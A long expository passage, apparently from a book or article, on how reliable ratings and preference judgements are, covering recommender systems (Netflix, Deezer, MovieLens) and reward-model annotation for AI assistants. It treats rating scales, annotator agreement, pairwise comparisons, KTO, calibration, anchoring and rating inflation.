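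The system can't ask users to re-rate everything, so it has to choose which ratings to check. Amatriain and colleagues found that re-asking about extreme ratings helped more than re-asking about middling ones, even though middling ratings are the least consistent. A mistaken five-star rating can lead to a series of bad recommendations, and RMSE gives large errors extra weight. Amatriain and colleagues also suggest putting most of the questions to inconsistent users, whom the system can find by having everyone re-rate a few films first.

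### Repeated listening

Implicit signals are harder to test this way because the second occasion is never quite the same as the first. A person who plays a song again has already heard it, which may change how much she likes it.

Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, studied this at the music-streaming service Deezer, using about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 songs. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a listen and anything shorter as a skip. They then calculated how likely people were to listen to a song again, rather than skip it, after each number of earlier listens. They consider the behaviour a dependable sign of interest when nearly everyone listens, but when listens and skips are about equally common, a single listen or skip is close to random.

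Recommenders often treat more plays as a sign of more certainty, as the method of Hu and colleagues does. At Deezer, the chance that someone would play a song again rose until about the tenth play, then fell as some people tired of it. People were particularly likely to replay a song about 24 hours after they last heard it, perhaps because they were on the same commute. According to Deezer's summary of the study, someone playing a song for the ninth time after a one-day gap shows a strong and regular pattern, while someone on a fortieth play after very long gaps is much less predictable.

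The researchers then gave more weight to the dependable interactions when training a recommender. For each user, they hid two songs the user had later played and counted how many appeared in the recommender's top ten suggestions. On Deezer's data, the recommender found 2.47 per cent of the hidden songs, compared with 2.39 per cent under the best standard weighting. On data from Last.fm, another music site, it found 3.51 per cent, compared with 3.43 per cent. These relative gains of 2 to 3 per cent were statistically significant, though most users had played a typical song only once, which gave the method little data to use.

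Sguerra and colleagues measured how uniformly many listeners behave in the same situation, not whether one listener would do the same thing twice, so this is a different kind of reliability from Hill's. A man who plays a song for the fiftieth time counts as unpredictable by their measure, although his own behavior may be very consistent. And when a woman skips a song on the twentieth play, the skip may not be an error, but an accurate sign that she has grown bored with the song.

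### How often annotators agree

Developers of AI assistants usually report how often two annotators choose the same response from a pair. This does not directly measure whether either annotator would make the same choice again. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that their choices matched their annotators' only about 63 per cent of the time.

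OpenAI had screened and guided its annotators more than Anthropic, so one would expect a gap in this direction. But screening can't be the whole explanation, because a second group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without the screening test agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Agreement also depends on the responses being compared. Almost everyone will prefer a correct answer to gibberish, but two competent answers may divide people evenly.

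A limit on reward models follows from these figures, much as the magic barrier follows from re-ratings. Suppose that every pair has a better response, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

The solution is e = 0.16, so even a perfect reward model, one that always picks the better response, would match an annotator's label only 84 per cent of the time. A developer who saw that score might think the model was wrong about one pair in six, when all the mistakes were in the labels. Random errors needn't spoil the reward model, because they tend to cancel out over many thousands of pairs. But if all annotators make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, the model will learn it.

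The 84 per cent figure depends on errors being spread evenly over the pairs. Suppose instead that annotators all agree on 46 per cent of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54 per cent, where the two responses are equally good. Two annotators would still agree on 73 per cent of pairs, all of the first group and half of the second. But the best possible model would also match only 73 per cent of labels, because it can do no better than chance on the random ones. Reality is probably somewhere in between, with more disagreement on close pairs than on clear ones, as the Bradley-Terry model also implies.

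Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by annotators whose labels they had trained on. The models could have improved by almost 12 percentage points if the annotators' errors were spread evenly across pairs, but had nearly reached the limit if those errors were concentrated in close pairs. We can't tell which is true from the agreement rate alone.

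### Error or difference of opinion?

The calculation so far treats all disagreement as error, but annotators may want different things. For example, the user who is about to quit his job to become a musician could get a reply that asks about his savings or one that cheers him on. If 84 per cent of annotators sincerely prefer the first and 16 per cent prefer the second, two annotators chosen at random will agree 73 per cent of the time, the same rate that a 16 per cent chance of error produces.

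How a developer should handle disagreement between annotators depends on whether it comes from error or from differing opinions. One common way to deal with noisy labels is to have three annotators judge each pair and go with the majority. If each errs 16 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 7 per cent of the time, so the extra labels are worth collecting. But if the annotators have different opinions, the vote discards the minority's view. A reward model with no user terms has to do the same, while one that takes the annotator's identity as an input could in principle predict every label correctly.

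For films, most disagreement between people seems to reflect real differences in taste. If two people had identical tastes, the noise that Hill and colleagues measured would lower the correlation between their ratings only to about 0.83. In a sample report from that service, one man was compared with 243 other viewers, and the seven most similar to him had correlations with him of 0.41 to 0.59. Two nationally known film critics had a correlation of only 0.22 with viewers' ratings, though critics may be judging by a different standard.

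Judgements of AI responses may not be like this. Taste has little bearing on whether a program runs, so when annotators disagree about code, at least one of them has often made a mistake. Judgements of tone, length and how much to caution the user depend more on taste, as film ratings do. Annotators who interpret "helpful" differently would also keep disagreeing. But one person's judgements can vary a good deal too, as they did for the PRISM annotator who scored the same neutral reply very differently on two occasions.

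Ouyang and colleagues also tested their reward models on annotators whose labels were not in the training data, and accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent. This suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the annotators shared. It does not show that the labels they failed to predict were noise, because the models could not represent individual opinions.

Asking annotators to judge the same pairs again would separate the two explanations. They would match their own earlier choices every time if all disagreement were opinion, but only 73 per cent of the time, as often as they match each other's, if it were all error. If the figure were 85 per cent, each annotator would be making random errors on about 8 per cent of pairs. Without those errors, two annotators would disagree on about 17 pairs in 100 instead of 27.

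Developers seldom report how often an annotator makes the same choice twice, although this would be easy to measure. They could show each annotator a few old pairs again some weeks later, mixed with enough new ones that the annotator is unlikely to recognise them. They should also swap the order of the two responses in some of the repeats, since an annotator who always favours the first one would otherwise look perfectly reliable.

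## How much one rating can tell: stars, thumbs and comparisons

When Netflix replaced stars with thumbs, it received three times as many ratings, but each one was a choice between two options instead of five. Whether the company gained or lost information depends on the resolution of the two scales, which is how much one rating can reveal about a preference. More points allow finer distinctions, but people don't always give the same item the same rating, and this noise can obscure the extra detail. If a viewer wavers between seven and eight out of ten for the same film, a recommender learns little from which of the two he picks.

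### Preference bits

*How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) measures resolution in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumb can therefore carry at most one bit, and a rating out of ten can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

To estimate how much a rating carries in practice, they use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

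I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The sum covers every combination of values, and it is zero if X and Y are unrelated. Ideally X would be a person's preference and Y her rating, but nobody can observe a preference directly. Kluver and colleagues instead compare two ratings that the same person gave the same film at different times. Each rating reflects the preference plus noise, so the first can't reveal more about the second than it reveals about the preference. The mutual information between the two ratings is therefore a lower bound on how much information one rating reveals about the preference, an amount they measure in "preference bits".

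Suppose people give thumbs up and thumbs down equally often, and repeat their choice 86 per cent of the time. Two thumbs up then has a probability of 0.43, as does two thumbs down, and each mixed pair has a probability of 0.07. The formula gives 0.42 bits. It would give 1 bit if people always repeated their choice, and 0 if they repeated it only half the time.

Kluver and colleagues used film re-ratings collected by Cosley and colleagues to estimate how much information one rating carries. They estimated 0.423 bits for a two-point scale, 0.825 for six points and 0.813 for ten. The information nearly doubled from two points to six but did not increase from six to ten. The ten-point ratings carried only about a quarter of their theoretical maximum. In simulations, extra points also helped only up to a limit, which depended on how noisy the ratings were.

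The lower bound holds only if the two ratings have nothing in common except the preference, and the preference stays the same between them. If someone remembers her first rating and copies it, the estimate will be too high. Rating habits can also inflate it. If one person presses thumbs-up for almost everything and another for almost nothing, both will often repeat their ratings, and their habits will be counted as information about films. A change of mind is less of a problem because it makes the two ratings less alike, which only lowers the estimate.

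The true figure may also be well above the bound. In the thumbs example, if each person either likes or dislikes a film and presses the wrong thumb about 7.6 per cent of the time, people would still repeat their rating 86 per cent of the time, but one thumb would carry 0.61 bits about the preference instead of 0.42. The gap between the bound and the true figure may differ between scales, so the ratio of the two-point and ten-point estimates is only approximate. A better test would assign people to different scales at random and have them rate the same films twice, but Kluver and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had done this.

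### What a finer scale costs

Sparling and Sen (2011), in *Rating*, measured how much work different scales take. In an online survey, 348 people gave 12,847 ratings to films they remembered and to Amazon product reviews, which they read on the page and judged for helpfulness. Each person used four scales:

| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per product review | Items rated | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
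|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" button only | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs up or down | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| 100-point slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

Thumbs saved little time compared with stars, and the difference was not statistically significant. People also liked stars better, with 83 per cent satisfied with them against 54 per cent for thumbs. To measure mental effort, Sparling and Sen had participants click a button whenever it turned red, on the theory that people respond more slowly when thinking harder. Participants responded clearly faster when rating with the "like" button, but the other three scales didn't differ reliably from one another.

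The slider took 31 per cent longer than thumbs for films but only 10 per cent longer for product reviews, because people spent most of their time reading the reviews. An AI assistant's replies also take time to read. If an annotator spends two minutes reading a reply, scoring it out of seven instead of giving it a thumbs up or down adds little to the total time.

Kluver and colleagues divided their preference bits by these rating times and got 0.108 bits per second for a two-point scale and 0.188 for a ten-point scale. Sparling and Sen didn't test a ten-point scale, but the ten-point figure implies about 4.3 seconds per film, between their times for five stars and the slider. On these estimates, a person who spends a fixed amount of time rating gives more information about their preferences with the ten-point scale.

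Most viewers don't have a fixed amount of time to spend on rating, though. In *Exploring the Design Space of Rating Interfaces* (2012), 16 people rated films through four interfaces, and one of them said that after a two-hour film, "I don't care about 30 seconds more". For such a person, whether she rates at all matters more than how long it takes.

### Did Netflix gain information?

By the estimates above, about 1.9 thumbs (0.813 / 0.423) carry as much information as one rating out of ten. Netflix got three thumbs for every star rating. If every thumb carried 0.423 bits, three would carry 1.27 bits, 56 per cent more than the 0.81 bits from one rating. Netflix would still get as much information as from the star rating if the two extra thumbs each carried only 46 per cent as much as an ordinary thumb.

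However, the estimates may not transfer to Netflix. Its five-star scale probably carried no more information than the six-point scale, which if anything makes the comparison more favourable to thumbs. But the information in a thumb also depends on how often people use each option. In Sparling and Sen's survey, 38 per cent of thumbs were down. If only 10 per cent were down on a real service, each thumb would carry at most 0.47 bits, even if ratings were perfectly repeatable. Lopsided use also reduces the information in star ratings, as on YouTube, where hardly anyone used the middle of the scale.

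It is also uncertain whether the extra ratings were as good. People in the survey rated only 6 per cent more items with thumbs than with stars, so ease of use alone probably doesn't explain the tripling of ratings. However, the survey's participants had come to rate things, and casual viewers may be more easily put off. If Netflix members rated more because they now understood that rating would improve their recommendations, the extra thumbs may have been thoughtful. But even a thoughtful thumbs-up for a crime drama adds little after forty others.

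Netflix probably gained information overall, because the margin is wide. That doesn't show whether its recommendations improved, because preference bits measure how repeatable a rating is, not how well it predicts viewing.

### Comparing instead of rating

A pairwise comparison avoids some problems with rating scales. Two people who disagree about what four stars means can both say they prefer *Alien* to *Aliens*. A person who has given thirty films five stars can still put them in order.

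Comparisons may be more repeatable too. Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, found them almost 20 per cent more stable over time than ratings. Their *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011) reports that the sessions were fifteen days apart, and that participants found comparing films and television series easier than rating them but felt more in control when rating. Greater stability doesn't necessarily mean more information, though. A comparison has only three possible answers (A, B or equal), and people can repeat an answer more easily when there are fewer to choose from. Thumbs are easier to repeat than ratings on a ten-point scale for the same reason, yet they carry less information.

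Comparisons are also more accurate in some tasks with a correct answer. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Half of the participants estimated quantities such as people's ages or the distances between cities, and the other half only chose the larger of two. The researchers checked how often the first group's estimates put a pair in the wrong order. For distances, the error rate was 46 per cent for estimates and 17 per cent for direct comparisons. For ages, it was 17 and 13 per cent. Comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven experiments, which suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting.

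They also finished faster, partly because comparing two items takes one answer instead of two. But an estimate contains more detail than a comparison, so Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better overall only when their noise is low enough. They recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Matters of taste have no correct answer, but researchers can check whether people agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings using both ratings and comparisons, with five experts for each of three types of painting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' agreement about how to order the paintings was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, though agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers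 equalised the numbers. Comparisons don't always have this advantage. In *Rating or comparing?*, people judged how expected the outcomes in short videos were, and the two formats were about equally reliable.

In a crowdsourced experiment, 600 people judged ten popular paintings with stars, by pairwise comparison and by magnitude estimation, which means giving each painting a number in proportion to how much they liked it. They then saw the three rankings their own answers had produced, without labels, and chose the one that best reflected their taste. The ranking from comparisons was the most popular, whatever order people had done the tasks in. But that ranking used 45 judgements, one for each pair of paintings, while rating the paintings took ten. The comparisons also took longer.

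### What a comparison leaves out

The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten films to 4,950 for a hundred. A system can rank the films with far fewer comparisons by inserting each new film into a ranked list, comparing it first with the middle film, then with the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. That takes at most 573 comparisons for a hundred films, which is still nearly six times as many answers as rating each film once.

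*Exploring the Design Space of Rating Interfaces* tested this method. Participants took longer with it than with a row of stars that showed their earlier ratings, and they thought the result was less accurate. One wrong click could put a film in the wrong half of the list. Some pairs were also hard to judge because, as one person put it, "One is funny, one has a great story".

The shortcut also relies on people being consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, fewer than half of the participants broke this rule in three minutes of comparisons, and most of those did so only once or twice. Many of the contradictions involved "equal" answers. A person may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C.

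A ranked list also doesn't show which films a person likes. A participant in the interface study complained that the list had no line separating the films he liked from the rest. This matters for a recommender because the best of five films a member dislikes is still a bad suggestion. Zhao and colleagues had the same difficulty with paintings, because comparisons within each type couldn't show whether the best landscape was as good as the best figure painting. They solved it by taking paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points, then used the comparisons to order the other paintings around them.

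Comparisons of AI replies lose the same information. If two replies both invent a legal case, an annotator who must choose between them will label one as preferred, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. One remedy is to let annotators answer "both good" or "both bad", and people seem able to use such labels consistently. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators judged 100 pairs of reasoning paths with those options, and all three gave the same answer for 70 pairs.

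### When scores and choices disagree

If ratings and comparisons measure the same preference, a person who scores reply A above reply B should also choose A when comparing the two. This is usually true of films. When participants in a study by Jones and colleagues preferred one film in a comparison, their ratings reflected that preference 92.5 per cent of the time.

Ratings and comparisons match much less well for AI replies. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same replies from Alpaca, an early open model. The two formats gave the same result in only 40.6 per cent of 500 human comparisons. Random answers with the same overall share of wins and ties would have matched about 33 per cent of the time.

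In most of the mismatches, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, often because both replies had received the same score. These made up about 45 per cent of all pairs. The two formats gave opposite winners in another 14.2 per cent, which is about a third of the 41.5 per cent of pairs where both gave a winner.

Some of this is noise. A fourth annotator's choices matched the verdict of three others only 62.7 per cent of the time, even counting half a match when only one side called a tie. The replies also came from the same small model, so many were probably close in quality, whereas people comparing films often have a clear favourite. But the format may also change what people pay attention to. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the replies separately marked the denser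 one down for not following the instructions.

The feedback format can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies. They measured how much this raised Alpaca's win rate against a stronger model. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised it by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

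Later work doesn't establish either format as the correct one. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, found that comparing replies side by side can exaggerate unimportant differences in tone or style. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), human annotators often contradicted themselves when comparing complex, high-quality replies.

### Slightly better or much better?

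Many developers ask annotators how strongly they prefer a reply, which keeps some of the information that a plain comparison loses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how repeatable these answers are. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again. They preferred the same reply in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

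The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the gap is in the expected direction, and the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their reward model. If every changed answer were a reversal, the overall figure of 68 per cent would correspond to a resolution of about 0.1 preference bits per comparison, a quarter of the estimate for a thumb on a film. Some people will have switched to "about the same" instead, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It suggests that a single comparison between two competent replies carries little information, and that developers need a great many of them.

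### Learning from a single thumb

Someone who presses thumbs-down in a chat window has usually seen only one reply, so the developer has no pair of replies to train on. The developer could train a reward model to predict the thumbs, as Meta did with hearts. In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a more direct method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains the assistant itself on replies labelled "good" or "bad". KTO is named after the psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

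*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the formula. For each reply, the software calculates r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write that reply now than before training. It compares r with a reference point z₀, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version overall:

value of a good reply = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

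value of a bad reply = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep it is. Training adjusts the model to raise these values, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the reference point. Suppose β and both weights are 1, z₀ is 0.2, and a reply has become twice as likely, so r is 0.69. Its value is 0.62 if the user liked it and 0.38 if not. Developers can use the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for lopsided feedback, such as by giving each thumbs-down more weight when thumbs-up are far more common.

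The curve is flat at both ends, so KTO makes only small corrections for replies far from the reference point. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares KTO with binary classifier optimisation, a 2025 alternative that treats r as a prediction of whether the user will press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The alternative's corrections keep growing as the prediction gets worse. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a reply that has a value of only 0.02 under the formula above, the correction is about 50 times as large as KTO's. That helps if the rating is correct, but KTO should be safer if the user pressed the wrong button.

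KTO often does as well as training on pairs. *SLIME* (2026) describes it as matching or exceeding direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs. *Bathys* (2026), which presents an AI agent that searches for information, tried both methods on the same pool of data and got better and more stable results from KTO. Other papers apply KTO to parts of an answer, such as single steps of a mathematical solution in *Step-KTO* (2025) and single functions of a program in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

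However, the labels for Bathys came from the agent's own runs and those of a stronger model, not from users, and a program can check whether code works. These results show that a developer can do without pairs when the labels are good, but thumbs from users are often ambiguous. A thumb reflects the difficulty of the question and the user's mood as well as the quality of the reply. Users who ask for tomorrow's lottery numbers may give every honest reply a thumbs-down. In a comparison, the same person judges two replies to the same question, so these influences largely cancel out.

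### Which format to buy

For a film service, thumbs are better if they bring in at least twice as many ratings of similar quality. Stars make more sense when people will rate anyway, or when other customers will read the average. There seems to be little reason to use a scale with more than about six points.

Comparisons are most useful for choosing among items that are already good. Thumbs can't separate two films that a member loves, since both get a thumbs-up. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues simulated a system that starts with ratings, which use less of its budget, then spends the rest on comparisons, mostly between the top items. In one set-up, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating, and getting the best items right mattered most. Using only one format gave a correlation with the true scores of about 0.6, while a mix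 gave over 0.9, even when one format got just a tenth of the budget. That simulation had a very large budget for only 100 items, and its artificial raters behaved exactly as the model assumed. In a simpler simulation, where ratings and comparisons used equal amounts of the budget and pairs were chosen at random, mixing the formats brought no benefit.

Most of the work in comparing two AI replies is reading them, so developers should ask annotators several questions about each pair: which reply is better, by how much, and whether either is good enough to send. Users want only one reply, and a second doubles their reading, so a thumbs up or down is usually the most developers can reasonably ask of them.

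## Calibration: does the same rating mean the same thing from everyone?

Two viewers can each rate films consistently and still mean different things by four stars. One gives four stars to any film she didn't find boring, while the other saves them for the best films of the year. Raters are calibrated when the same rating means the same thing across raters, times and settings.

"Calibration" also has two meanings unrelated to how people use a rating scale. A model that predicts clicks is well calibrated if, for example, people click about 70 per cent of the time when it predicts a 70 per cent chance. Engineers also call a list of recommendations calibrated if it matches a person's mix of interests, so that someone who watches seven romances for every three thrillers gets suggestions in about that ratio.

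### Correcting for generous and harsh raters

Suppose two people have rated the same four films:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Eli | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Three stars is Dana's lowest rating and Eli's highest. If the recommender subtracts each person's mean, both sets of ratings become +1, 0, 0, −1, and the two turn out to have the same taste. *The Impact of Rating Scales on User’s Rating Behavior* (Gena, Brogi and colleagues, 2011) describes an adjustment of this kind as usual practice.

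Mean-centring can mislead when people have rated different films. If Dana had seen only acclaimed films, her high average might reflect the films rather than her generosity, and subtracting it would make her four-star ratings look lukewarm. Matrix factorisation handles this better because it estimates the user's offset, b_u, together with the film offsets, so it can attribute part of a high average to the films.

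An offset also can't correct for differences in how widely people spread their ratings. One person might use only ones and fives, while another uses only threes and fours. Dividing by each person's standard deviation helps, but it still treats every step on that person's scale as equally large. For someone who has given only three films five stars, the step from four to five is much bigger than the step from three to four.

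Koren and Sill (2011), in *OrdRec*, dropped that assumption. Their model gives each film a hidden score y for each user, and gives each user a personal set of thresholds that divide the scores into one star, two stars and so on. The chance that the user gives a film r stars or fewer depends on how far the score is from the threshold t_r at the top of that band:

P(rating ≤ r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_r − y)))

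Suppose a film has a score of 2 for both Dana and Eli, but the threshold between four and five stars is 1 for Dana and 3 for Eli. Dana then has a 73 per cent chance of giving it five stars, and Eli 27 per cent. The model needs only the order of the options, so it would also work with labels such as "good" and "very good". But on a five-star scale it has to learn four thresholds per person, which is difficult when someone has rated only six films.

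### Converting one scale into another

A service that changes its rating scale, as YouTube and Netflix did, has to decide how to convert the old ratings to the new one. The obvious method is to space the ratings evenly from 0 to 1, so that position k on an n-point scale becomes (k − 1) / (n − 1). Three stars out of five becomes 0.5, and a thumbs-up becomes 1, the same as five stars. But people also give a thumbs-up to films they would have given four stars, and perhaps three.

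Cena, Gena and colleagues (2017) argue in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* that a fixed formula of this kind is not the best way to compare ratings from scales with different features. In one of their earlier experiments, people rated the same items on several scales, and 40 per cent of the ratings differed considerably from what a proportional conversion would give. A scale's appearance and labels can also shift ratings. People give higher ratings when the lowest point is labelled with a negative number, apparently because −4 seems worse than 1. They also lean towards whichever end of the scale is on the left.

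Gena and colleagues saw such a shift when 21 students rated eight recipes on seven scales. Two of the scales had three points: one used thumbs (down, middle and up), and the other was a slider with a negative number at the bottom. Ratings on the two scales correlated closely (0.861). But when they differed, students often chose the middle thumb and the top of the slider, which the proportional formula would convert to 0.5 and 1.

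Other evidence is more favourable to simple conversion. Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked MovieLens users to re-rate films on different scales. The new ratings correlated with the users' original five-star ratings at 0.829 on a half-star scale, 0.827 on a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero, and 0.706 with thumbs. The first two correlations are about as high as the 0.83 that Hill and colleagues found when people used the same scale twice, so switching to either of those scales seems to have added little noise. Cosley and colleagues concluded that designers could let users pick a scale and convert the results mathematically. However, average ratings were higher with thumbs and on the scale with negative numbers.

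The two groups therefore disagree less than they seem to. When the scale changes, people mostly keep their films in the same order, but their ratings shift up or down overall. A service can estimate this shift by having some users rate the same items on both scales, instead of assuming that the midpoints are equivalent.

### Ratings that follow a displayed number

All of these corrections treat generosity as a stable habit, but the same person can give different ratings depending on what is on the screen. In another part of *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues showed people a "predicted" rating for a film they had already rated. The prediction was their own earlier rating, raised or lowered by one point. People tended to move their new rating in the same direction.

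This could be a fault of memory, since some participants had seen the films long before. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) therefore had about 200 people rate an episode of a little-known comedy just after watching it for the first time. Beforehand, some read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both predictions. The episode averaged 3.48 stars from people shown the high prediction, 2.78 from those shown the low one, and 3.22 from those shown none.

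The gap was about as large when the prediction appeared after the episode, at 3.43 stars against 2.88. This suggests the prediction affected how people chose a rating more than how much they enjoyed the programme. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, small enough to have been chance. People seem to have treated the prediction as evidence and given it less weight when the source seemed poor.

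In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown next to predicted ratings from a working recommender. The researchers had shifted most of these predictions by up to 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved by 0.35 stars on average for each star of shift.

An effect of that size would make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose the system overestimates by one star how much someone will like a joke, and shows her the estimate. Her rating will then tend to be 0.35 stars higher than it would have been, so the measured error is 0.65 stars instead of 1. The system will also learn from the inflated rating. The ratings in Netflix's contest data may include some of this influence, since Netflix showed members its predicted ratings.

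The effect varied a great deal between people in the joke experiment, and a few people's ratings even moved away from the displayed number. For this reason, *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls correcting ratings afterwards "very problematic" and recommends preventing the bias when collecting them. Adomavicius and colleagues report in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakens the effect, though no design they tried removed it.

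A slider's starting position can pull ratings upwards, even when people earn less by following it. Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023), in *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, showed people a range on a slider and told them that a product's true quality was equally likely to be anywhere inside it. Participants earned more the closer their rating was to the truth, so the best answer was always the middle of the range. They rated too high when the slider's handle started at the top, but starting it at the bottom made no difference. Even with no starting position, they chose higher values than people who did the same task without being told that they were rating anything.

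A person's earlier ratings may similarly pull later ones toward them. *Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post on the contest, reports that a contestant named Potter found customers who had recently given many above-average ratings were likely to continue doing so. A contrast effect would do the opposite, making a decent thriller seem worse after several great films. The pattern could come from inertia in how people use the scale, but it might also come from a good mood or a week of well-chosen films.

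Developers who show annotators a suggested score to save time should expect the same problem. The annotators' scores would partly repeat the suggestion, and their agreement would look like evidence that the suggestion was right.

### Ratings that follow other people's votes

On many sites, people see earlier ratings before giving their own. High scores tend to attract more high scores, which could be because earlier ratings influence later ones or simply because the item is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations with an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers randomly gave some comments an up-vote and others a down-vote as soon as they appeared, and left the rest alone.

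A false up-vote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised the comments' final scores by 25 per cent on average. A false down-vote had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor explains in a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), that some readers followed the down-vote while others corrected it with an up-vote, and that the two reactions cancelled each other out.

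Taylor concludes that the false up-vote worked at least partly by changing people's opinions. The other possibility was that it attracted people who vote up everything, which the researchers could check because they observed the same users repeatedly. They found little evidence that false votes brought in a different kind of voter, but the same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes after seeing a false up-vote.

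Chatbots do not normally show users how others rated a reply, so this kind of herding should be rare in chat windows. A model's reputation could influence public votes in a similar way, but Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two AI models, hides the models' names until the visitor has voted.

### Rating inflation

Ratings can also lose their meaning over several years even if nobody changes the scale. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a website where employers hire freelancers and then rate them from one to five stars. The average score in 2007 was 3.74 stars, according to Quartz. Over six years, the share of workers who received five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

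Workers may have improved, or employers may have lowered their standards. To tell these apart, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from employers' written comments, then applied it to later reviews. If employers had become happier, the comments should have become warmer in step with the scores. The comments became only slightly warmer by comparison, and the researchers attribute more than half of the rise in scores to lower standards. This may be an underestimate, because employers could also have started writing kinder comments for the same quality of work.

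The website also asked employers for private feedback, which at first neither the worker nor future employers could see. Average private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent gave four or more stars in public. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public.

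Employers told the company that they feared retaliation or did not want to harm the worker, which explains why scores are high. The researchers' explanation for why scores keep rising is that a bad score does more damage as it becomes rarer. A four is a good score when the average is 3.7, but it can lose someone work when almost everyone has a five, so a considerate employer gives a five, which pushes the average up further.

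After ten months, the website began showing future employers the average of each worker's private scores, updated in batches to mostly hide who had given which score. Private scores immediately began to rise, although the tone of written comments barely changed. So anonymity did not keep employers frank once their scores had consequences for the worker. The 2022 version of the study finds that ratings rose in five online marketplaces.

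Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation where the rater has little personal contact with whoever gets the rating, as with products on Amazon. An AI assistant is a borderline case. Some users may feel rude giving it a thumbs-down because it talks like a person, but it can't lose a job or pursue them with complaints, so this source of inflation is probably weak.

Standards may instead rise as assistants improve and users get used to better replies. An answer that earned a thumbs-up in 2023 might get no rating now. A developer who saw the same share of thumbs-up then and now could wrongly conclude that the replies had not improved. Showing people an old reply and a new one side by side would avoid this, because they would judge both by today's standards.

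### When thumbs are fairer than stars

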